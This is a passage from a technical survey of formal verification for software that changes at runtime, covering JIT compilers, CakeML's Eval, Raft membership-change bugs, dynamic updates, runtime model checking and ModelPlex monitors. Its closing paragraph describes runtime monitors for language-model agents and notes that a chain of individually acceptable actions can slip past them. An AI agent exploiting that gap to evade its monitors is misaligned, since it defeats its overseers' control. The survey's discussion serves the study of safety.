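A profiler, the component that observes the program, has recorded that z is always 7 and x always 75 when the original version reaches its last line. The optimised version can then replace x × x + d with 5,626. If a later call has z = 8, the `Assume` instruction fails, and control returns to `check` in the original version with d restored to 1. The answer is still correct, although the processor calculated y × y unnecessarily.

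The `Anchor` instruction exists mainly for the proof. It marks a place where the compiler can rebuild the original state, and its semantics allow it either to continue or to return to the original code, at random. Inserting an anchor is correct because both choices lead to the same visible behaviour. Inserting an `Assume` after that is correct, whether or not its guess is a good one, because each of its outcomes corresponds to something the anchor could have done. At the end, the compiler replaces all anchors with no-ops, which is correct because continuing was always permitted.

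The main theorem covers every source program without errors and every rule for choosing optimisations. In all these cases, any behaviour of the compiled program is also a behaviour of the source program. The profiler isn't part of the trusted base. If it requests the optimisation of a call that does not exist, the compiler leaves the program unchanged. Barrière and colleagues point out that the result holds even if the profiler is designed to cause errors. An adaptive component can therefore influence how a program rewrites itself without weakening the proof of what the program computes, although a bad profiler could make the program slower.

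A correctness proof for an ordinary compiler compares two fixed programs. It defines a simulation, a relation between their states such that every step of the compiled program corresponds to steps of the source program with the same output. A just-in-time compiler changes the compiled program during the run, so no single relation is enough. Barrière and colleagues therefore made the current program part of the state, and used the invariant that some simulation exists between the current program and the original. When the system executes an instruction, this simulation gives the matching steps of the original program. When the system optimises, the proof only has to show that the new program simulates the previous one, because simulations compose. A limit on the number of optimisations prevents the system from optimising forever without running the program.

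The compiler may also replace a function while calls to it are in progress. Those calls finish in the old version, and new calls use the new one, so the simulation has to match both versions.

Barrière and colleagues did not verify the translation from a subset of the language Lua into the compiler's internal language, or the generation of machine code through LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. They also avoided the difficulty that Myreen tackled, because their compiler adds new versions of a function alongside the old ones and never alters compiled code.

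In 2023 Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie used CompCert as part of the back end for generating machine code. CompCert's proof does not cover the whole compiler, and testers have found errors in the unproved parts. The verified functions run as OCaml programs, so the researchers had to model how control passes among those functions, the machine code they generate, and the operations that install and start that code. An earlier system, Jitk (2014), also adapted CompCert's final phases, to compile small filtering and monitoring functions inside the Linux kernel. Those compiled functions run in a constrained environment that keeps them apart from the compiler.

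### New code that shares a program with old code

For some years, CakeML's compiler compiled only complete programs, before they ran. *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an operation called Eval, which lets a running program compile new source code and run the result. Old and new code can exchange values, including functions, and call each other. Eval's main purpose was to support Candle, a verified theorem prover whose users write new proof procedures during a session.

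In one demonstration, a user defines a function f that keeps subtracting 2 from a number until the result is below 2, then asks for the value of f at 123. The system compiles the definition, adding 1,540 bytes of code and 26 machine words of data to memory. It then compiles the request and prints the answer, which includes the number 1.

Running Eval is easier than defining what it means. CakeML's compiler translates a program through eight intermediate languages in more than 30 passes, and each pass has a proof that it preserves the program's meaning. Eval installs code as a list of bytes, which has no meaning as a program in an intermediate language halfway through compilation. Running the compiler backwards to recover the program is impractical, and storing all the intermediate versions alongside the bytes would be inefficient.

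The solution is an oracle, an object that exists only in the proof and contains every program that the current run will pass to Eval. In an intermediate language, executing new machine code means the following:

1. Take the next program from the oracle.
2. Compile it with the passes that remain between this language and machine code.
3. Check that the result is identical to the bytes supplied.
4. Continue by running the program from the oracle.

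Sewell and colleagues call the compiler in the second step a checking compiler. The real processor only executes the bytes. Each compiler pass translates the oracle's programs along with the main program, so the two always match. The proof of each pass gains one new case.

CakeML's semantics is deterministic once the outside input is given, so each run determines its own sequence of new programs. The proof first uses a version of the semantics that records these programs, then one that reads them back, and shows that the two versions agree throughout the run. The oracle therefore involves no prediction of what a user will type. Because the theorem covers every possible run, it covers everything a user could enter.

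Eval invalidated some assumptions about the rest of the program. A compiler with access to the whole program can simplify every use of a variable that is set in only one place, but code that arrives later could set the variable again. Sewell and colleagues restored the correctness argument by proving that each new piece of code writes only to newly allocated variables, a proof they describe as tedious. They had to disable another optimisation, which removes functions that nothing calls, for programs that use Eval, since later code might call those functions. The project added more than 450 sets of changes to a development of over 320,000 lines.

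The theorem about the compiler applies only to programs that use the language safely, and CakeML's type checker cannot establish this for a program containing Eval, because it cannot inspect code that does not exist yet. Sewell and colleagues therefore proved separately that the interactive system is safe. Their proof relies on the system type-checking every new piece of code before compiling it. This check protects Candle's theorems because the type system allows only the kernel to create a value of type "theorem", so a user's procedure may fail or loop forever but cannot create a false theorem. Candle adds further checks to protect these types.

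The stated limits are mostly at the border with the hardware and the operating system:

- CakeML's processor model includes neither caches nor memory permissions. An unverified C function clears the instruction cache after each installation, and the proof does not check that the system uses it correctly.
- The memory reserved for new code is writable and executable at the same time, which some operating systems forbid.
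- At the time of publication, Eval worked only on Linux with 64-bit x86 processors.
- The system never frees the memory that new code occupies. When the space runs out, the program stops with an error.
- The compiler inside the program has to start from the final state of the compiler that built the program. That state can't be part of the program without circularity, so the system reads it from a file, and the proof assumes that the file is correct.

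The first of these is a step back from Myreen's 2010 model, but CakeML has a far richer language and an optimising compiler. If the processor ran old instructions after a write to code memory, the program could misbehave even though the CakeML theorem would still be true. The system is reasonably fast in use. Candle loads its standard library of theorems in 98 seconds, with 4,356 uses of Eval, while the unverified HOL Light takes 75 seconds to load its corresponding library.

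### Patching a program while it runs

A compiler can be verified by comparing the code it generates with the source program. A hot patcher is harder to verify because it replaces instructions in a running program, often to close a security hole without a restart, and the new code is supposed to behave differently from the original.

*Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) extends Picinae, a Coq-based platform for proving properties of binary programs without their source code, to programs that modify themselves. The work appeared as a student poster at a programming-languages conference in June 2026. Buzzetti describes it as the first way to produce machine-checked proofs, with a small trusted base, of arbitrary properties of real code that changes parts of its own instructions. So far the evidence consists of a detailed proof for a toy program and a sketch of how to verify a realistic hot patcher, which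 remains unverified.

A finished proof of a patcher could show that the patcher writes the bytes it receives to the intended address, and that the program never executes a half-written instruction. It would not show that a later patch closes the security hole, because that depends on the patch itself. Either each patch needs its own proof, or the patcher must accept only patches from a class already proved harmless.

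The verified compilers avoid this problem by keeping more things fixed. Myreen's compilers and CakeML's can produce unlimited new code, but the generator stays the same. Any changes to installed code are of kinds listed in advance in the proof. Myreen's incremental compiler replaces a call with a direct jump, and the compiler of Barrière and colleagues makes a new version of a function by applying one or more of six kinds of transformation. The specification never changes either, since new code is correct if it behaves like the bytecode or source program it came from.

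These proofs do not cover replacing the generator. A CakeML user could enter the source code of a better compiler, and the theorem would guarantee that this compiler runs as written, but not that its output is correct. CakeML's semantics also defines Eval only for machine code that the original compiler would have produced.

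## Proofs about distributed systems changed while they run

A verified compiler can keep adding code to a running program because its generator and specification stay fixed. Distributed databases, which keep copies of the same data on several servers, change in another way when operators replace failed servers or add new ones while the database runs. A majority of the servers decides what the data are, so changing the list of servers also changes the decision rule.

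In Raft, servers elect a leader, and each server keeps a log, a numbered list of commands. The leader of the current term adds entries to its log and sends them to the other servers. An entry is committed, and should be permanent, once a majority has stored it. A server votes for a candidate only if the candidate's log is at least as up to date as its own, and a log whose last entry comes from a later term is more up to date. Because any two majorities of the same servers overlap, at least one server that votes for a new leader has stored the latest committed entry, and that server would have refused a candidate whose log lacked the entry.

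This argument assumes that both majorities come from the same list of servers. *Adore* (Honoré, Shin and colleagues, 2022) describes changing that list as circular, because the servers must agree on each new list, but the list determines what counts as agreement.

### The error in Raft's membership changes

Diego Ongaro, one of Raft's two designers, proposed in his 2014 dissertation that operators add or remove one server at a time. The new list of servers is a log entry, and each server uses the latest list in its log, even if that entry is not yet committed. A leader can propose a new list only if it differs from the current one by at most one server and the leader's log contains no uncommitted list. These conditions seem to be enough, because any majority of the old list shares at least one server with any majority of the new one.

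In 2015 Huanchen Zhang and Brandon Amos were formalising the procedure for a course project when Zhang found, by hand, a run in which it fails. Ongaro announced the error. List C contains servers 1, 2, 3 and 4, list D contains servers 1, 2 and 3, and list E contains servers 1, 2 and 4. The last four columns of the table show each server's log.

| Step | Event | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Server 4 |
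|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Server 1 leads in term 1 | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | Server 1 adds D, then loses contact | C, D | C | C | C |
| 2 | Servers 2, 3 and 4 elect server 2 for term 2 | C, D | C | C | C |
| 3 | Server 2 adds E and copies it to server 4 | C, D | C, E | C | C, E |
| 4 | Servers 1 and 3 elect server 1 for term 3 | C, D | C, E | C | C, E |
| 5 | Server 1 copies D to the others | C, D | C, D | C, D | C, D |

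After step 3, E is committed, because servers 2 and 4 are two of its three members. In step 4, server 1 uses list D, and servers 1 and 3 are two of D's three members. Server 3 has never received E, so it can vote for server 1. The two majorities share no server, and step 5 erases a committed entry.

*Notes on Raft's Reconfiguration Bug* (2024) traces every known case to one cause. D and E each differ from C by one server, so their majorities overlap with C's, but they differ from each other by two, so their majorities may not overlap with each other. If the cluster had started with five servers, two competing removals would have been harmless, because each new list would have four members and need three votes, and two groups of three among five servers always overlap.

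Ongaro's repair forbids a leader from proposing a new list until it has committed an entry from its own term. Under this rule, server 2 must commit an ordinary entry before adding E, and committing that entry requires three of the four servers in C. Because server 1 is out of contact, those three are servers 2, 3 and 4. When server 1 returns, it needs a vote from server 2 or server 3 to win under D. Both reject its request because they now hold an entry from term 2, which is later than anything in server 1's log.

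Joint consensus, an earlier method for Raft, never had this error. While a change is in progress, each decision needs a majority of the old list and, separately, a majority of the new one. Two competing changes therefore both need a majority of the same old list.

The one-server limit is also stricter than necessary. According to *Notes on Raft's Reconfiguration Bug*, it is enough that every majority of the old list overlaps with every majority of the new one. A cluster of four could shrink to any two of its members in a single step, because a majority of the old cluster has at least three servers, a majority of the new one has two, and both are drawn from the same four.

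### MongoDB's protocol in TLA+

*Logless Dynamic Reconfiguration* (2021) presents the database company MongoDB's own procedure for changing membership in its relative of Raft. Each server stores a single configuration (a list of members, a version number and a term) outside the log. Servers compare configurations by term, then by version, and adopt any newer than their own. A newly elected leader writes the new term into its configuration and must get that configuration committed before making further changes. This has the same effect as Ongaro's repair.

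The designers model-checked the protocol's safety on finite instances and wrote a proof in prose, but neither is conclusive. Another protocol, EPaxos, came with a TLA+ specification and a handwritten safety proof, yet researchers found a safety error in it several years later.

Schultz, Dardik and Tripakis (2021), in *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol*, therefore proved MongoDB's protocol safe with TLAPS, for any number of servers and any number of changes. They proved two properties:

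- If an entry is committed in one term, every leader of a later term has it.
- No two different entries are committed at the same position in the log.

The proof uses an inductive invariant with 20 conditions. Seven of them are enough to show that no term has two leaders. Others describe the logs or relate configurations to committed entries, and one is just that every configuration has at least one member. The model has eight kinds of step, one of which changes the membership. Schultz and colleagues had to show that each kind of step preserves each condition, which gave 160 goals.

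Finding the invariant took one to two person-months. TLC helped by searching small instances for steps from a state that satisfies the proposed invariant to one that violates it. Each such step showed that a condition was missing or wrong. Writing the proof took about four more person-months and revealed no further errors in the invariant. The specification, invariant and proof total 3,189 lines, which TLAPS checks in 38 minutes on a laptop. When a proof step failed, TLAPS did not show whether the claim was false or merely too hard for its provers.

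The result does not cover liveness, so it does not rule out that a membership change could halt the database. It also applies only to an abstract model, and Schultz and colleagues leave a formal link to real implementations for future work.

### The same problem in Coq

Honoré and colleagues used Coq to study reconfiguration at about the same time. Their model, Adore, represents the system's history as a tree that forks wherever the servers' logs disagree. The tree records every election, command, commitment and change of membership, together with the servers that supported it. Safety means that all committed entries lie on a single branch.

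The main difficulty was a circular argument. The usual proof that no term has two leaders requires the majorities that elected them to overlap. After several membership changes, those majorities are guaranteed to overlap only if both leaders have the latest committed entry, but this entry is unique only if no term has two leaders.

Honoré and colleagues avoid this circularity by induction on the number of membership changes between two points in the tree, counting back from each point to where their branches split. If there are none, the usual proof for a fixed list applies. If there is one, the rules for proposing lists, including Ongaro's repair, guarantee an overlap. If there are more, the tree splits into a smaller tree, which is safe by the induction hypothesis, and a branch with only one change.

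The proof works for any definition of a majority, provided that any group able to decide under one list of servers overlaps with any group able to decide under the next. Raft's single-server changes and joint consensus both satisfy this, as does a scheme in which one permanent server takes part in every decision. Another scheme lets designers choose the size of the deciding group. If all n servers must agree, operators can safely add or remove n − 1 at once, but a single crash stops the system. Definitions and proofs for six such schemes take about 200 lines in total.

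One person needed about two weeks to prove safety for a fixed membership, and three more weeks to include membership changes. Honoré and colleagues compare this with the five to six months spent on MongoDB's protocol, and attribute the difference to Adore's tree. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model of MongoDB's protocol already describes each server's log, whereas Adore needs a further proof, another 13,800 lines of Coq, to connect its tree to separate servers exchanging messages. The lower-level model used in that proof also allowed Honoré and colleagues to extract a working OCaml program, which they ran while shrinking a cluster from five servers to three and enlarging it again. The Coq proofs do not cover the extraction, the OCaml compiler or the network library.

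Both projects treat the list of servers as data and keep the condition for accepting a new list fixed, just as the locking rule stayed fixed in the printer example. They also assume that servers may crash but otherwise follow the protocol. *AdoB* (Honoré, 2024) presents Coq proofs of safety and liveness that also cover Byzantine servers, which may behave arbitrarily or maliciously.

Protocols published in 2026 for Byzantine servers still limit how the group can change and rely on induction. *Transaction-Driven Dynamic Reconfiguration for Certificate-Based Payment Systems* (2026) assumes that enough correct members of the old group remain after each change to form a quorum, since the system might otherwise stop making progress during the change. *Seamless Reconfiguration for DAG-BFT (Technical Report)* (2026) numbers the configurations and proves that the guarantees for each one carry over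 to the next. Machine-checked proofs often leave out such changes. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of verified consensus protocols, describes a proof of LibraBFT's core protocol that covers only one configuration and leaves reconfiguration to future work.

### Keeping the specification and the code in step

A proof about a model does not help if the code doesn't behave like the model. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, tackled this problem in a Microsoft product. The framework (CCF) has 63,000 lines of C++, and its developers merge about 16 sets of changes a week. Its protocol began as Raft but has changed so much that Raft's proofs no longer apply. Rewriting CCF in a proof assistant was not an option, so Howard and colleagues wrote a TLA+ specification and tested the code against it.

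Their method is called trace validation. They added 15 statements to the code that record events such as sending a message or becoming leader. After a test run, TLC searches for a behaviour of the specification that matches the recorded events, and one match is enough. The record omits some events, such as the loss of a message, so TLC tries the possibilities to fill the gaps. If no behaviour matches, the code, the specification or the recording is wrong, and an engineer has to find out which. The checks run automatically as developers change the code.

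Setting this up, including improving TLC, took about two engineer-months. For a smaller specification, which describes what CCF guarantees to its clients, changing TLC's search order cut the time to check one trace from about an hour to less than a second.

Howard and colleagues report six serious errors in the protocol, five affecting safety and one affecting liveness, which were all corrected before they affected users. One resembles Raft's error. During a membership change, CCF counted votes over the combined old and new lists instead of requiring a majority of each. Suppose the old list is servers 1, 2 and 3, and the new one servers 3, 4 and 5. Servers 3, 4 and 5 are a majority of the combined five, so they could elect a leader. If servers 1 and 2 have not yet received the new list, they could elect another leader in the same term. Under the correct rule, the first election fails because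 it has only one vote from the old list.

The vote-counting code had been correct until CCF's developers introduced reconfiguration and failed to update it. TLC found the error after 48 hours of exhaustive search on a machine with 128 processor cores. The error had caused no harm in use because operators happened to add and remove servers one at a time.

The liveness error also involved reconfiguration. A server leaving the group could stop responding before every possible future leader knew of its removal, which could leave the remaining servers permanently stuck. The specification originally described this part of the protocol too simply to show the problem.

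Ordinary tests triggered some of these errors without detecting them. In one existing test, a server discarded entries that it needed to keep, but the test's checks were too weak to detect this. Trace validation exposed the error because it compares every recorded event with the specification. The developers' first fix for another error passed all the tests and went into the product. Months later, after they had made the specification more accurate, a simulation showed that the fix itself violated safety.

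Trace validation covers only the runs that the tests produce, and production versions of CCF do not record these events. Exhaustive search of the specification was too slow for routine use without tight limits on the number of terms, requests and membership changes, so Howard and colleagues relied mainly on random simulation for everyday checks. The resulting assurance is weaker than a proof, but it applies to the code that Microsoft runs.

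*Specula* and *OmniLink* (both 2026) develop the same technique, trace validation. *Specula* uses it to check TLA+ models of existing code, such as the Raft implementation in the database ScyllaDB. *OmniLink* reports a failure if the system, the recording statements and the model are inconsistent, without assuming that any of them is correct. It does assume that TLC and its own logging and trace-handling tools work correctly.

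### Replacing the program itself

Some systems let operators replace a server's program without stopping it. The old program's data stay in memory, and a function called a state transformer converts them to the new program's format. To verify such an update, one must first define what makes it correct. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) shows why two general definitions fail.

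One of these definitions requires the updated program to behave exactly as the old one did, which rules out fixing errors and adding features. The other requires the program to eventually reach a state that the new version could have reached by itself. An update that disconnected every user would meet this second requirement, but one that kept existing connections might not. For example, version 1.1.2 of the file server vsftpd introduced a limit on connections from a single host. If a host already has more connections than the limit and keeps them open, the updated server never reaches such a state, although most operators would want to keep those connections.

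Hayden and colleagues instead ask programmers to write down what a client should experience if an update happens in the middle of a session. For a database, the specification might say that a client stores any value under any key, does anything else that leaves that key alone, and then reads the same value back. They found that most such specifications follow one of three patterns, which they applied to Redis, a widely used database:

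| Pattern | Requirement | Example from Redis |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-compatible | Behaviour stays the same throughout | Reading a key returns the value stored under it |
| Post-update | New behaviour is correct once the update has happened | Version 1.3.8 adds a command that increases a stored number |
| Conformable | Behaviour stays the same under a changed interface | Version 1.3.12 renames the command for intersecting sorted sets |

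Other changes need their own specification. For example, before version 1.3.8, Redis kept a set in the database after a client removed its last element, but later versions delete the set. The specification must therefore define which behaviour is correct before the update and which after.

Ordinary verification tools work on a single program, so Hayden and colleagues merge the old and new versions into one. In simplified form, the merged program contains code like this:

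```
get(k):        if updated then get_new(k) else get_old(k)

update point:  if not updated, either carry on,
               or convert the data and set updated to true
```

The verifier must consider both updating and not updating at every update point, so it covers every permitted moment for the update. Function calls already in progress finish in the old code, as they do in the real system. Hayden and colleagues proved that the merged program has no assertion failures exactly when the original program, updated at any permitted point, has none. A tool without built-in support for updates can therefore check an update. The method handles only single-threaded programs.

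The researchers tried it with two tools, Thor and Otter. Thor can prove that a property holds for all runs, but it handled only small examples, and not all of those. In one update, which turned a collection that allowed duplicates into one that did not, Thor proved that the state transformer kept every element but not that it removed all the duplicates. It also found an accidental mistake by the researchers that could have crashed the program. Otter explores a program's possible paths but may not cover them all. It handled six successive updates of Redis, a program of about 12,000 lines. To make this feasible, the researchers reduced "does anything else" to a single operation from a short list. Checking a merged program took about four times as long as checking a single version.

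*Formalization and Verification of Behavioral Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Zhang, Ogata and Futatsugi, 2013) likewise aims to verify how a system behaves after an update, not only that its data have the right types. It uses algebraic specifications.

### Changes described in advance

These proofs work because the kinds of change are few and described in advance. MongoDB's servers may adopt countless membership lists, but only by steps the proof already covers. Hayden and colleagues' method allows far more varied changes, since the new version can be almost any program. However, that version must exist before the check begins, and each later version needs another check.

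Proofs about membership do not cover changes to the protocol itself. *Systematization of Knowledge* warns that even a small change to a protocol's logic may require extensive revision of its proof. AI may greatly reduce the work needed for such revisions. In *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), an AI agent proposes new consensus protocols, describes them in Lean and tries to prove them safe. If an attempt reveals a flaw, the agent must revise the protocol and its specification before trying again. Experts define the safety properties beforehand, and researchers must still check by hand that each Lean specification describes the intended protocol and its assumptions.

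## Verification repeated or enforced while an adaptive system runs

An adaptive system may need to change within seconds of an unforeseen event, leaving no time for an engineer to check the new version before installing it. The system can instead keep a model of itself and its surroundings, update the model from observations, and repeat the check whenever the model changes. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues argued for this approach in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (2012).

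They express correctness as S, D ⊨ R. Here S describes the software, D lists assumptions about its environment, R lists the requirements, and the formula means that R follows from S and D. An assumption in D can become false without anyone touching the software, for example when an outside service becomes less reliable. The original proof then contains no error, but it no longer describes the system's situation. The software responds in a loop with four stages:

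1. Monitoring: it records what happens and updates the numbers in D.
2. Analysis: a model checker tests whether R still follows.
3. Planning: if R no longer follows, the checker looks for another configuration, a new S, that satisfies R.
4. Execution: the software switches to that configuration.

The model is usually a Markov chain, a set of states with transitions whose probabilities depend only on the current state. Unlike the TLA+ tools, a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can calculate how likely a Markov chain is to end correctly.

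### A failure rate that rises

One of the examples that Calinescu and colleagues give is a medical-assistance system. It sends a patient's data to an analysis service, and the result may lead it to change the patient's drugs, call an alarm service or do nothing. After a call to the analysis service, the probability of a failed alarm before the next request must be at most 0.005. In the logic that PRISM uses, with U for "until", this is:

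analysis-service ⇒ P≤0.005 [¬request U failed-alarm]

Let y be the failure rate of the analysis service and x that of the alarm service. A successful analysis calls for an alarm with probability 0.12. An alarm therefore fails after an analysis with probability

P₁ = (1 − y) × 0.12 × x

With y = 0.0015 and x = 0.04, P₁ is about 0.0048, just within the limit.

The system updates x by Bayesian learning, which combines earlier evidence with new observations. If the earlier evidence is equivalent to 1,000 calls with 40 failures, and 10 of the next 100 calls fail, the new estimate is 50/1,100, or about 0.045. This violates the requirement, so the system looks for another alarm service and finds one with an estimated failure rate of 0.03.

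| Moment | Alarm service | Estimated x | P₁ | Within 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 0.040 | 0.0048 | Yes |
| After 100 more calls | A | 0.045 | 0.0054 | No |
| After the switch | B | 0.030 | 0.0036 | Yes |

Patients can also request an alarm directly, and failures of those alarms raise the estimate. The system may therefore switch before any alarm raised after an analysis has failed.

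Calinescu and colleagues write that such checks give "irrefutable proof" that the new configuration meets its requirements, but the proof is about the Markov chain, which depends on estimates. If service A suddenly starts failing on every tenth call, the estimate in this example does not cross the limit until the thirtieth call. If A has not changed, two chance failures in the first six calls are enough to trigger a switch. Giving recent calls more weight shortens the delay but makes false alarms more common.

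The environment may also contain other adaptive systems. Suppose many clients leave service A at once and overload service B, whose failure rate then rises. Each client's check was correct for the rate it had estimated, but the clients' decisions changed that rate, and they could keep switching back and forth. Calinescu and colleagues raise a related problem in cloud computing, where applications compete for the same infrastructure. They also ask how much one component can learn about what another does if it can observe only the other's external behaviour. Their early work on this question assumed that the other component behaves regularly, but a learning agent may not.

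Speed is less of a problem if only the numbers in the model change. A checker can derive the formula for P₁ once, before deployment, and the running system then inserts new values, which takes negligible time even for a large system. A change to the model's structure, such as a new step between analysis and alarm, requires a new formula. Another method reuses results for the parts of a model that a change does not affect, and has made checking up to 100 times faster.

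### ENTRUST

In safety-critical industries, developers often have to provide an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method that completes this argument while the system runs. Before deployment, developers use the model checker UPPAAL to verify properties of the component that controls adaptation, for example that it never gets stuck. Evidence about particular configurations depends on conditions known only at runtime, so the argument initially leaves blanks for it. After each adaptation, the system fills them with new results from PRISM.

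The researchers built two test systems:

| | Underwater vehicle | Currency trading |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How fast three sensors take measurements | Speed and reliability of outside services |
| Requirements | At least 20 accurate measurements and at most 120 joules per 10 metres | Success with probability at least 0.9, and an average response within 5 seconds |
| Configurations to check | 147 | 64 |
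| Time to check them all | Under 1.5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |
| Fallback after 2 seconds without an answer | Stop moving | Place no order |

In one simulated run, the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 switched on when sensor 3 slowed from four measurements per second to one. Without adaptation, the vehicle would have collected only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. ENTRUST checked the 147 combinations of sensors and speeds, replaced sensor 3 with sensor 1, and raised the speed to 3.2 metres per second. A switched-off sensor produces no data, so the vehicle periodically turned degraded sensors back on briefly to check whether they had recovered.

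Checking time grows exponentially with the size of the system, and a check that finishes after the deadline is useless. Six sensors and the same 21 speeds would give 1,323 configurations, which would take about 13 seconds to check at 10 milliseconds each, well past the deadline. Calinescu and colleagues consider their implementation suitable for up to hundreds of configurations, though they expect faster methods to raise that limit. In earlier work on a similar vehicle, storing recent results and checking likely future configurations in advance often made choosing a configuration more than ten times faster.

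The design allows for slow checks because the fallback does not depend on them. UPPAAL verified before deployment that the controller selects a speed of zero if the analysis takes more than two seconds. At the highest speed considered, 5 metres per second, the vehicle travels at most 10 metres in those two seconds.

The large trusted base includes PRISM, UPPAAL and the program that executes the controller, which the researchers tested but did not prove correct. They also assumed that the rest of each system worked and that its requirements were right. They introduced all the failures in simulation.

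### Monitors derived from proofs

ENTRUST updates the numbers in a model but keeps the model's form fixed. A model of a physical system can also have the wrong form, for example if it omits a leak in a pipe. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a safety proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) address this with runtime monitors, which check whether the proof covers each step as it is observed and intervene if it does not.

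Their running example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds m litres and currently contains x. A controller sets the flow f, in litres per second, and runs again within ε seconds. The model has two parts:

- Control: choose any f with −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.
- Physics: dx/dt = f, for at most ε seconds, and x never falls below zero.

After t seconds the tank contains x + ft litres. Since t is at most ε, a positive flow adds at most m − x litres, so the tank cannot overflow. The theorem prover KeYmaera X can check this argument for any number of control cycles.

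Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, contains 9, and the controller runs every two seconds. The highest permitted flow is 0.5. ModelPlex provides three kinds of monitor:

- A controller monitor checks each decision before it takes effect. It would reject a flow of 0.8, which could bring the contents to 10.6 litres.
- A model monitor compares successive measurements. After two seconds at a flow of 0.3, the tank should contain 9.6 litres. If the sensor shows 9.7, something outside the model is adding water, and the monitor starts a fallback action, such as draining the tank.
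- A prediction monitor checks whether a decision would still be safe if the physics differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

The tank has not overflowed at 9.7 litres, so a monitor that tested only the safety requirement would not react until water had already spilled.

To derive a monitor, KeYmaera X starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones. It transforms this statement into arithmetic that a computer can evaluate quickly, and proves that the arithmetic implies the original statement. If the arithmetic is true, the safety proof covers the observed step. The arithmetic may be false even for a step that the model allows, so a monitor can raise false alarms. Sensors are never exact, and a practical model has to allow for limited measurement error, clock drift and disturbance.

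Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank whose controller commanded an unsafe flow after 4 seconds, which the controller monitor replaced. From 12 seconds onwards, a little extra water flowed in. The controller monitor didn't detect this because the controller's commands were still within their limits, but the model monitor detected the extra inflow at 14 seconds. The fallback kept the water within bounds because the disturbance was small. KeYmaera X also automatically produced controller monitors for cruise control, speed limits and a ground robot, in 2 to 24 seconds each. At the time, it could not produce model and prediction monitors for the more complicated systems.

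Monitors measure a system only at certain moments. To guarantee safety between measurements, a designer has to assume a limit on how far actual behaviour can deviate from the model, because no controller can keep a system safe against unlimited disturbances. A fallback can also fail if the monitor detects a violation too late. A monitor can block a bad command before it takes effect, but it can detect a physical deviation only by its effects. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends ModelPlex to partially observable systems, recovery in the model depends on the fallback acting at the start of the violation.

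Some systems have no suitable fallback. Unlike the underwater vehicle, an aircraft in flight cannot stop. In a multi-agent system, an action that is safe for one agent may obstruct the others. For example, an agent that halts while holding the printer lock stops the others from printing.

### Learning inside proved limits

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by letting it try actions and rewarding good results, so the controller may try dangerous actions before it has learned to avoid them. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) uses ModelPlex monitors to restrict what such a controller can try. At each step, the model monitor checks whether the previous transition fits the model. If it does, the controller may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. Otherwise, it may choose any action.

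They proved that if the model of the environment is accurate, the controller reaches only safe states, both during and after training. The proof works for any learning algorithm because learning affects only the choice among actions already proved safe, as with the printer lock.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car and can accelerate, brake or hold its speed relative to the car in front. They trained it by Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state, then tested it from 12,848 starting states. The results after 100,000 training steps were:

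| Training | Crashed | Fell behind | Kept a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Q-learning within proved limits | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The limits prevented every crash, and the restricted controller also did its job more often. But when started from 96% of the starting states, it still lost the car in front. Falling ever further behind satisfies the safety requirement, and the theorem does not guarantee that the controller will learn to do better.

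In another experiment, the simulator shifted the distance between the cars by two units with 5% probability, which the model did not allow for. After the same amount of training, the restricted controller crashed from 5 starting states and Q-learning alone from 10,561. Fulton and Platzer attribute all the restricted controller's crashes to the injected faults. These results are encouraging, but the theorem no longer applies, and the method removes its limits on the controller exactly when the model has failed. It does so because actions proved safe in a wrong model may not be safe in reality, and recovery may need a different action. When the researchers also rewarded the controller for returning to conditions that fit the model, crashes at the highest of three disturbance levels fell from 41 to 34.

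### Several models of the environment

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) dropped the assumption that designers know the correct model in advance. Their system starts with several candidate models, each with its own proved control limits. It discards any candidate that contradicts an observation and takes only actions that are safe under all those that remain.

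Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its controller has not yet determined whether the road is wet. The car can slow by 8 metres per second every second on a dry road but only 4 on a wet one, so it needs 25 metres to stop if the road is dry and 50 if it is wet. At first, the controller must keep at least 50 metres clear. If the car brakes and slows at the higher rate, the controller can discard the wet-road model and allow a smaller gap. One version of the algorithm favours actions that rule out candidate models, because fewer candidates leave the controller more freedom.

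If one of the candidate models is accurate, no observation contradicts it, so it remains in the set and every action the system takes is safe under it. To make it more likely that the set contains an accurate model, designers can apply what Fulton and Platzer call verification-preserving model updates, which change a model's equations, control limits and safety proof together. These updates take a lot of computation, so they are easiest to do before deployment.

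In the example, the method would fail on ice, because neither candidate model describes it, or if rain began after the car had discarded the wet-road model. The method also needs an action that is safe under every remaining model, and no such action exists if one model requires braking and another requires accelerating.

These conditions are harder to meet when the environment contains other learners, because a candidate that describes another driver's current habits may be accurate during testing and wrong a week later. A candidate that specifies only how hard the other car can brake still applies as its driver learns, provided the driver stays within that limit.

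### Monitors for language-model agents

Agents built on language models usually act through software tools, for example to send a message or transfer money. In their 2026 review, Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on these agents. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. But its guarantees cover only single actions or short sequences, and a series of individually acceptable actions can still cause harm.

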